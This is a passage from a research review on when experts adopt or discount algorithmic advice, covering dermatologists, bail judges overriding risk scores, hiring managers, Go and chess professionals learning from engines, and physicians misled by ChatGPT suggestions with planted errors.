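| Skin lesions (Küper and colleagues) | 10% | 14% |
| Knee MRI scans | 16% | 9% |
| Ulcerative colitis on video | 34% | 22% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 34% | 15% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 37% | 15% |
| Heart tracings | 41% | 14% |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% |
| Colon growths (Reverberi and colleagues) | 77% | 36%, or about 53% for clear advice |

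The procedure probably explains much of the difference in how often the two groups switched. The dermatologists had set a slider moments earlier, and changing it meant admitting a mistake. The endoscopists gave a new diagnosis weeks after their first, with the AI's label already on the screen, so they had no recent answer to defend. In the six other experiments, where doctors had a recent answer to defend as the dermatologists did, the helpful rate was above 41% only for the spinal X-rays, and that figure is based on 47 chances to switch.

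Committing to an answer first does not explain the 223 dermatologists' lack of selectivity, because the helpful rate was higher than the harmful one in all six. Unlike those dermatologists, people across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, which include the endoscopists and two other groups of dermatologists, adopted right advice that contradicted them more often (34% of cases) than they abandoned a right answer (about 20%).

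Harder cases do not explain the dermatologists' result well. The AI's errors in that experiment fell on difficult lesions, but AI errors fell on difficult cases elsewhere too. Doctors judging inflammation in the small bowel were initially right on 46% of the cases the AI got wrong and 85% of those it got right. That gap was much wider than the dermatologists', yet these doctors were still selective.

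Every task in the table involved an image, a video or a tracing, so being able to look at the evidence again can't be enough either. How much experts can learn from a second look may matter. Before advice, the dermatologists, who had an image of each lesion and no patient history, were right only 64% of the time, while the endoscopists, who had a moving view of each growth, were right 77% of the time. If the image did not show clearly whether a lesion was malignant, checking the AI's answer against it would not have helped the dermatologists much.

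The dermatologists also had no useful signal of how reliable each AI recommendation was. Küper and colleagues placed the recommendation at a random distance of 15 to 25 points from the end of the scale, so a recommendation of 85 was no more reliable than one of 75. This was a reasonable way to keep the display from influencing the results, but it removed a cue that the endoscopists had used well. The endoscopists also had 504 clips to get used to their AI's behavior, while the dermatologists had 24 lesions.

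Low trust in AI may have made the dermatologists less willing to switch at all. In the survey *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, only 24.6% of Australian dermatologists were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer, and 30.3% said its error rate would have to match the best dermatologist's. Dermatologists who hold AI to that standard could easily dismiss one advertised as 80% accurate, even if they themselves are right 64% of the time.

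## Judges overriding pretrial risk scores

A judge who overrides a pretrial risk score decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They estimated that 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, while the other 10% made more accurate ones.

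### The score, the recommendation and the override

A *pretrial risk score* predicts how likely a defendant is to commit misconduct before trial, based on the outcomes of past defendants. In this city, misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. It recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new crime and releasing all others, sometimes with regular check-ins.

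Judges see the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains details the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes. They usually decide from this report, before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. An *override* is a decision that goes against the recommendation. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they got out at any point before trial, so setting bail that a defendant can't pay counts as detention.

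The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The published rates work out to roughly these numbers per 1,000 cases.

| | Algorithm recommended release | Algorithm recommended detention |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 744 | 84 |
| Detained | 101 | 71 |

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention. Judges released about 83% of defendants and the algorithm recommended releasing about 84%, so the overrides mostly changed which defendants were released rather than how many.

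### The missing-outcome problem

If the judges were overriding selectively, the 84 people they released against the algorithm's advice should have been less likely to commit misconduct than the 101 they detained against it. But someone in jail can't skip court or get arrested again, so nobody can observe what those 101 people would have done. Researchers can't solve this *missing-outcome problem* by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones, because judges try to detain the people who seem riskiest.

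Angelova and colleagues got around the problem by using how the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so defendants who arrive at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, but some judges release about 70% of them and others more than 95%. A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate of the whole population. The researchers estimated that rate by fitting a line through the judges' results and extending it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct from 12% of them, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release.

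The same method works for any group of defendants, including everyone whose score is below a certain cutoff. The researchers could therefore estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions, using whatever cutoff gave the same release rate as a particular judge. They then calculated

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

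where both rates are shares of the people released. Without equal release rates, a strict judge could look more accurate than the algorithm just by detaining more people.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's (standard error 0.5). In the 1,000 cases above, about 20 more people would miss court or be arrested again. The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 percentage points, and a more cautious version of the method still gives a share of at least 87%. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same 90% estimate.

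They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This result is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Per 1,000 cases, that is 147 people in total and about 132 among the 828 released, which leaves only 15 of the 172 detained, or 9%. That would mean the judges detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. But the 14.7% could be off by about 2 points in either direction. At 16.7%, about 20% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges' choices would have been slightly better than random.

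A simpler comparison also suggests that many judges were poor at picking out risky defendants. Stricter judges would have had lower misconduct rates among the people they released if they had used the extra detentions on the riskiest people, but they did not.

Judges varied widely around the average of 2.4 points. The differences were not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise). The evidence that the best judges beat the algorithm is weaker. An estimated 10 percent of the 62 judges did, or about six people, but the standard error is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero.

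### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to find out what set the better ones apart. They classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes more than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. On average, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. Luck probably exaggerates this gap, since the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared.

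The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. They also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model on each group's past decisions, using only those inputs, and estimated that the two groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rates if each had always followed its model. In practice, the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse, which suggests that only the high-skill judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

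Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was strongly related to risk. They were more likely than high-skill judges to release people when the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors predicted misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges said they put more weight than low-skill judges did on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to impose money bail, and less on race.

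Low-skill judges also seemed to overreact to unrelated events. In the four shifts after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points, even though a different judge had usually released that defendant. High-skill judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant, but the extra detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct.

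If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, high-skill judges may owe some of their success to the release conditions they set rather than to better predictions. They were 9 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to require drug or alcohol treatment and similar conditions, and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges set money bail more often.

Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict whether a judge was in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the researchers tested several traits, so this could be due to chance.

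### Managers overriding a hiring test

Managers who often overrode a hiring test also got worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers using a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. New hires stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test. Managers could still hire anyone they liked, and those who more often chose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one hired people who left sooner. This study also had missing outcomes, because nobody can measure how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. It partly solved this problem by looking at applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired later. Greens hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Managers who made more exceptions did not get workers with higher output per hour, so they don't seem to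 have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for productivity. But the data did not include job offers, so some apparent overrides may have happened because a green applicant turned the job down.

### When the judge and the score have different goals

A judge might override a risk score because of something the score leaves out, such as fairness or the harm that jail does to a defendant's job and family. Such an override may raise the misconduct rate without being a mistake. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't penalise a judge for thinking detention is more harmful than the algorithm's designers assumed. The law in this city also bars bail judges from considering anything other than the risk of misconduct.

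Judges may have other goals, so Angelova and colleagues tested several. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in release rates among people equally likely to commit misconduct. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer by this measure, so the less accurate ones do not seem to have sacrificed accuracy for fairness.

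These tests can't rule out that judges have goals that depend on a defendant's personal circumstances. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 20% risk of misconduct and detains someone with no children and a 10% risk. Many people would find that defensible, but the tests count it as a loss of accuracy. The researchers checked their results separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. They did not report the same check for parents or for people with jobs.

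Whether the judge or the algorithm makes better decisions can also depend on how much weight each kind of error is given. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether judges saw a risk score and its recommendation when choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. Judges decided differently from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and 25% when they had, but seeing it did not significantly improve their decisions. Always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

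In the Dane County comparison, judges alone were clearly preferable to the algorithm alone on missed court dates if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those values, the data could not show which was better. This doesn't necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the comparison did not hold release rates equal. The algorithm may have ranked defendants well but recommended cash bail too often.

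Judges may also be protecting themselves. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova and colleagues found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that judges changed their decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright interprets this as recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame for releasing someone who goes on to commit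 a crime if the algorithm had recommended release.

Some overrides may come from facts missing from the data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, but did not compare them to a risk score. Simple rules predicted most of each magistrate's decisions, but between 2% and 33% fitted none of the rules that predicted that magistrate's decisions well. The researchers read the records for a sample of these exceptions, and every one involved a data error, a charge from outside the county or a detail that the data left out. An algorithm using the same data would have missed these facts, but their presence in the records does not prove that they caused the decisions.

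The magistrates' usual rules also differed, giving the same result as their colleagues' rules in only about 55% of similar cases. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. They may have disagreed about goals, since a judge may see youth as a sign of risk or as a reason for mercy. Manchanda and colleagues did not measure what defendants did after release, so their results can't show which magistrate predicted misconduct better.

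## Professional Go and chess players learning from superhuman engines

A Go player who rejects a computer's move can play it out after the game, whereas a bail judge never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Professional Go players have had programs much stronger than themselves since about 2017, and top chess players have had them for longer. Both groups have learned from these programs, but it is much less clear whether they can tell when a program is wrong.

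In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete to control territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, four games to one. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. DeepMind published a description of AlphaGo but did not release the program. Professionals could not train with a superhuman program until February 2017, when the free program Leela began using a method similar to AlphaGo's.

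### What an engine shows a player

An *engine* is a program that evaluates game positions and recommends moves. According to Choi and colleagues, a modern Go engine suggests three to five moves for any position, estimates the player's chance of winning after each one (the *win probability*) and shows the five to ten moves likely to follow. The player can also enter a different move and see the best reply.

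Suppose the engine gives its own move a 56% chance of winning and the player's move 51%. The player can enter their own move, look at the engine's reply, try to answer it, and continue until the problem is visible on the board. Players call this sequence a *refutation*. The engine doesn't explain its moves in words, but a strong player can often work out the reasons from the lines it shows.

Go professionals are not allowed to use engines during matches. Chess players also typically consult them before a match or when analysing a game afterwards, as Yang notes in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*. The experiments with radiologists and dermatologists measured how far people followed advice on the case in front of them, while the Go data show how well players decide on their own after studying with an engine. A player who has learned a lot this way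 might still resist advice in the middle of a decision.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player in 2020, said in interviews quoted by Choi and colleagues that professionals used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. He said those discussions became "almost meaningless" once an engine could score every move.

### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had the superhuman engine KataGo choose its own best move, and then compared the two moves' win rates:

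decision quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 54% of the time and the player's 51%, the player's move scores 97.

Decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. Such moves naturally come later in the game as the database grows, but after 2016 and 2017 professionals started to play them earlier.

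These novel moves improved more than other moves. The table shows the researchers' estimates in percentage points of win rate, relative to the quality of other moves before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before AI, a professional who tried something new gave up about 0.6 points compared with other moves. Afterwards the cost was only about 0.1.

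Despite the paper's title, the novel moves themselves explain very little of the overall improvement. Each game has only one novel move among the 60, so the extra half-point gain from these moves adds less than 0.01 points to average quality, compared with about 0.6 points from moves in general. Novelty could still matter indirectly if a new opening move leads to positions that professionals handle better, but this comparison does not test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the better decisions.

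The study also had no comparison group, because superhuman engines reached the whole profession at about the same time. But the quality of play had barely changed in the previous 66 years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if something else had caused the rise.

### Which players improved most

Choi and colleagues compared professionals' moves before and after Leela's release. They used another engine, Leela Zero, to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the release, the average move had a win probability 2.47 percentage points below that of Leela Zero's top choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Moves that cut the player's win probability by at least 10 points became a third less common.

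The improvement grew over time. When the analysis allows for trends, players were about 0.15 points better than expected in the first quarter after the release and about 1.3 points better by the end of 2019, which is roughly half of the original gap.

Players younger than 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and this difference appeared only after the release. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points.

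Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players are less averse to algorithms and better able to use them, but they had no data on who used an engine. Younger players may instead have spent more time studying or found it easier to replace old habits. Older players also improved, so any aversion they had to algorithms did not stop them from learning.

Two other comparisons support the view that the engines caused the improvement. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where people had shown much less interest in AlphaGo. Professionals also did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older program. It was rated just under 2,000 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, while the best humans were at about 3,800. Extra practice against a program was therefore not enough, and professionals seem to have needed one that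 played better than they did. With such an engine, even the best players improved. The top tenth narrowed their gap to the engine by up to 44.8%, and the bottom fifth by up to 49.3%.

### Copying the engine or understanding it

After Leela's release, players chose the engine's first choice more often, and the increase was 3.1 percentage points larger for younger players than for older ones. The difference was 2.5 points for moves in the engine's top three and 1.8 points for moves in its top five. Choi and colleagues take this as confirmation that players were learning from AI. It is good evidence that the moves came from the engine, but players could have improved and produced the same pattern by memorising engine moves without understanding them.

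Younger players' extra gain was also concentrated in the opening. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies that about two-thirds of the total came in the first 30. The researchers' explanation is that players are most uncertain early in the game and so have most to learn there. The pattern is also consistent with memorisation, which is easiest in the opening.

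Shin and colleagues tested memorisation more directly, by looking for improvement in places where a memorised move should not have helped.

| Moves examined | If players had only memorised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from KataGo's choice (about 60% of the total) | No gain in quality | Quality rose |
| Moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have left known sequences | No gain in quality | Quality rose |
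| Replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices | No gain in quality | Quality rose |
| Novel moves that differ from KataGo's choice | No earlier novelty | Novel moves came earlier |
| Novel moves, after adding 600,000 engine moves to the older games | Little or no increase in novelty | The increase hardly changed |

The tests make it very unlikely that players only recited KataGo's moves, but they are weaker evidence against looser kinds of copying. Many professionals trained with other engines, whose top move may differ from KataGo's, and engines show several good moves at once. A player who memorised Leela Zero's top move or KataGo's second choice would therefore be counted as departing from the AI. Players can also reuse a memorised corner sequence when the whole-board position is new, which could help them well after move 20. Most professionals probably both copied AI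 moves and improved their own judgement.

Many players may also have learned the same things from the engines. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge of the game while reducing diversity. Diversity could have fallen even as novelty rose if players replaced the old openings with a similar set of engine ideas and then combined those ideas in new ways.

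### Chess computers and AlphaZero's ideas

Chess players began training with machines decades earlier, when the machines were much weaker. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unobtainable in the Soviet Union until 1989, so for 12 years only one of the two groups could train with them. The researchers measured skill mainly by Elo rating, from which one can predict results:

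expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating advantage ÷ 400))

Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points, which would lift the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. The effect is small partly because it averages over everyone in the region, including players who never used a chess computer. Soviet players caught up after 1989.

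Only players who were weaker than the best computer on sale at the time benefited, which is consistent with Crazy Stone's failure to help Go professionals. Players with access to the computers also became worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the machines' consistency, since an opponent that never tires offers little practice in punishing careless mistakes.

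By the 2020s, researchers could search an engine for ideas that no human had taught it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked in its internal activity for patterns linked to a plan over several moves, and kept those that contained something not found in human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then picked positions to illustrate each concept.

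The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested four grandmasters rated above 2600. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, and finally attempted new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The preprint gives their scores, but the number of positions in each test is inferred from the totals it reports.

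| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together they went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to a single position.

One of the positions shows how a line of play can persuade an expert. The grandmaster immediately put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the Black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not moved. After going through the lines, the grandmaster called the idea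 "clever" and explained what the pawn move changed. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves for that concept in the first test and two out of four in the last.

The experiment is small, and the preprint describes no comparison group that took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier positions in the second test or from practice with this kind of puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative got no credit.

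In the last test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suspect that the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies. It resembles the discounting in earlier sections, except that the grandmasters distrusted a move they had thought of themselves, and nobody had told them the engine preferred it.

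### Advice in the middle of a decision

Chess players make less effective use of advice that arrives while they are deciding. In *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their evaluations after seeing the answers of a stronger or weaker adviser. High-quality advice did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, largely because weaker players lost more by ignoring it. Many tournament players presumably study with engines at home, but that did not make them good at taking advice while deciding.

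Expertise may itself reduce trust in AI advice. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built an AI decision aid that explained its recommendations and tested it in an online experiment. Participants who knew more about the subject trusted the aid less. They conclude that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for people with little expertise. That makes sense if only experts can check an explanation. A Go engine's lines are of little use to a beginner, who can't see why the final position is bad. But lower trust could reduce both helpful and harmful switches to the AI's advice, as it seems to have done among the dermatologists.

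Following advice and learning from it can also conflict. RealKM (2026) describes a chess experiment in which AI support either gave players the answer or prompted them to think for themselves. Both kinds of support improved play compared with none. Players who received answers improved more at first, but those who received prompts played better later. An expert who declines an answer may therefore be less accurate now but gain some skill, although a doctor with a patient waiting can rarely justify that trade-off.

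### Why the players learned

Go professionals had clear reason to believe that engines played better than they did. The match with Lee was only five games, and an evenly matched opponent would win at least four of them about 19% of the time. But stronger engines soon followed, and according to Choi and colleagues, even the best professionals now have no chance against them. No comparable contest could settle whether an AI is better than a particular physician, partly because experts can disagree about the right diagnosis.

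But a player learns very little about a single move from winning or losing. Suppose one opening move wins 52% of games and another 50%. By the usual statistical standards, a player would need nearly 10,000 games with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An engine gives an estimate for both moves within seconds. Bilalić (2024) notes in *Computers and chess masters* that successful learning normally requires immediate feedback, and before engines, a professional could get such feedback on a move only from other people.

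This feedback comes from the engine itself, so it is not an independent check. A player who accepts that a move was bad because the engine's evaluation dropped is still relying on the engine's judgment. A refutation is better evidence because the player can see the lost stones or the exposed king directly. The engine's overall record gives players a reason to take a surprising move seriously, and the continuations it shows let them check the move. A radiologist who sees "45%" beside an X-ray has no similar continuations to explore.

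Wolczynski and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn whether their diagnosis was right. In their experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice and never found out who had been correct. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, even though all of it was sound. Go professionals, by contrast, came to play more like their engines over the years. The lack of feedback could plausibly explain this difference, but the two situations differ in many other ways. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline in acceptance to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment.

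Competition must have helped too. A professional who ignores engines will face opponents who don't, and the leading tournaments pay their winners hundreds of thousands of dollars. Clinicians who ignore a diagnostic aid don't face opponents who use one, and the clinicians at Johns Hopkins thought less of a colleague who relied on one. Younger players' results against older ones improved, which suggests that this pressure was real.

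Go professionals also took time to improve. Their gains were small in the first quarter and several times larger by the end of 2019, whereas physicians in most experiments had an hour or two with an unfamiliar system. If researchers had tested Go players for one afternoon in early 2017, they might have concluded that professionals resist superhuman advice.

These conditions arrived almost together in Go, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed. The Crazy Stone comparison suggests that having a superior adviser matters, and the comparison with Japan suggests that exposure matters. Neither Go study isolated the effect of refutations. Researchers could do so by giving some players only an engine's recommended moves and others the same moves with lines to explore, then testing both groups later without the engine.

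### Whether the players were selective

The Go studies can't show whether professionals resist an engine selectively, because they score moves with an engine. The engine's preferred move gets a perfect score, and any other move can only match it or score lower. If a professional correctly rejected a bad recommendation, the move they played instead would count as a mistake.

Engines also make few bad recommendations for professionals to reject. Suppose an engine's move is better in 98 of the 100 positions where it disagrees with a professional. Accepting every recommendation would give the better move in 98 positions, only two fewer than spotting every engine error, and would take far less effort. High adoption of engine moves therefore shows that experts can overcome discounting, but it provides almost no information about their helpful and harmful switch rates.

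Players sometimes have good reason to depart from an engine's recommendation. The engine's win probability is based on strong play from both sides for the rest of the game, but a move that gains two points may require a follow-up that only an engine would find. A professional who knows this may do better with a simpler move. That knowledge is a form of private information, since the engine's evaluation doesn't account for which positions a particular player handles badly. The measures in both Go studies would still count the simpler move as worse.

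Years of training with an engine that is nearly always right could make players less alert to its mistakes. The chess players who trained with computers became worse at punishing human blunders, and a similar loss of practice might make people check an engine less closely. Engines do have weaknesses, and Schut and colleagues cite research suggesting that deliberately altered inputs can mislead AlphaZero.

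Researchers could test this by using a much stronger later engine to sort the moves that Leela recommended in 2017 into good and bad. If professionals adopted the good moves more readily than the bad ones, they were filtering the advice of a program that could beat them. If they adopted both at the same rate, they were probably following the advice indiscriminately. Researchers can also make the advice worse on purpose, as they did in a chess experiment that lowered the quality of the AI's recommendations.

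## How discounting can turn into uncritical acceptance

Physicians with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI still made worse diagnoses when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues let 44 of these physicians consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases. The half who saw suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases averaged 73.3%, while the others, who saw no planted errors, averaged 84.9%. The American physicians with access to GPT-4 in 2023 gained almost nothing from it, so physicians might seem to have swung from ignoring AI to trusting it too much.

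Physicians could go from discounting an AI's advice to accepting it uncritically without any change in how well they judge advice. If they decide whether to follow the AI based on its reputation rather than on what it recommends, they treat its right and wrong recommendations alike. They discount both while its reputation is poor and accept more of both as its reputation improves, so the helpful and harmful switch rates rise together.

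### What a better reputation does to the two rates

In the earlier 100-case example, an expert working alone gets 70 cases right and the AI gets 80. Suppose the expert at first switches to the AI's answer in 10% of disagreements, then in 90% after hearing good things about the AI.

| Per 100 cases | Switches in 10% of disagreements | Switches in 90% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful switches | 2.4 | 21.6 |
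| Harmful switches | 1.4 | 12.6 |
| Correct final answers | 71 | 79 |
| Correct final answers if the AI's accuracy falls to 20% | 65 | 25 |

The expert gets eight more cases right, so the change would look like an improvement in a trial that measured only accuracy. But harmful switches are nine times as common, and the expert now depends heavily on the AI staying accurate.

An AI's growing reputation can also make a selective expert less selective. Suppose an expert switches to the AI's answer whenever its reputed accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own. In disagreements where the expert is wrong, that confidence is 60% in four cases out of ten, 70% in three, 80% in two and 90% in one. Where the expert is right, it is 60% in one case out of ten, 70% in two, 80% in three and 90% in four. The AI's true accuracy stays at 80% as its reputation grows.

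| AI's reputed accuracy | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40% | 10% | 78 |
| 75% | 70% | 30% | 83 |
| 85% | 90% | 60% | 83 |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 80 |

This expert is selective only because they tend to be less sure when they are wrong. Once the AI's reputed accuracy exceeds even their highest confidence, they switch to its answer every time, including when they were right.

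Reputation affects how often people switch, even when it is unrelated to the quality of the advice. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often with a supposedly well-tested adviser as with one still being tested. In the public sample of Horowitz and Kahn, participants who had done best in practice switched in about 20% of rounds with the well-tested AI and 16% with the other. Those who had done worst switched at about the same rate with both. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether reputation increased switching equally for each.

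### Errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions

Qazi and colleagues ran their trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, randomly assigning 22 physicians to each group. Physicians had 75 minutes for the six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or conventional resources. Because the suggestions were already prepared, poor prompts were not the obstacle they may have been in the American trial.

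According to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the scoring grid was essentially the one from the American trial.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

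These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the cases in the second group had no planted error. If physicians in that group did as well as the other group on the error-free cases, they named the correct top diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors, 29 points below the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the participants who consulted it, their accuracy on the cases with errors was about 41 points lower.

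But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from right advice helping the physicians who received it. The two switch rates depend on how accurate the physicians would have been without advice, as these rough estimates for the top diagnosis show.

| Assumed accuracy without advice | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate |
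|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62% | 18% |
| 85% | 37% | 27% |
| 90% | 5% | 31% |

If the physicians would have got 75% right on their own, they were quite selective. At about 87%, they would have followed right and wrong advice at equal rates, and above that they would have followed wrong advice more readily. The trial is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead trained physicians, but it doesn't show that the physicians accepted suggestions uncritically. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training could have protected physicians somewhat, made them more willing to trust ChatGPT, or done neither.

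Scores varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if some physicians caught an error that others adopted. NEJM Clinician suggests that physicians may accept errors because language models write so plausibly. This is a reasonable guess, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly.

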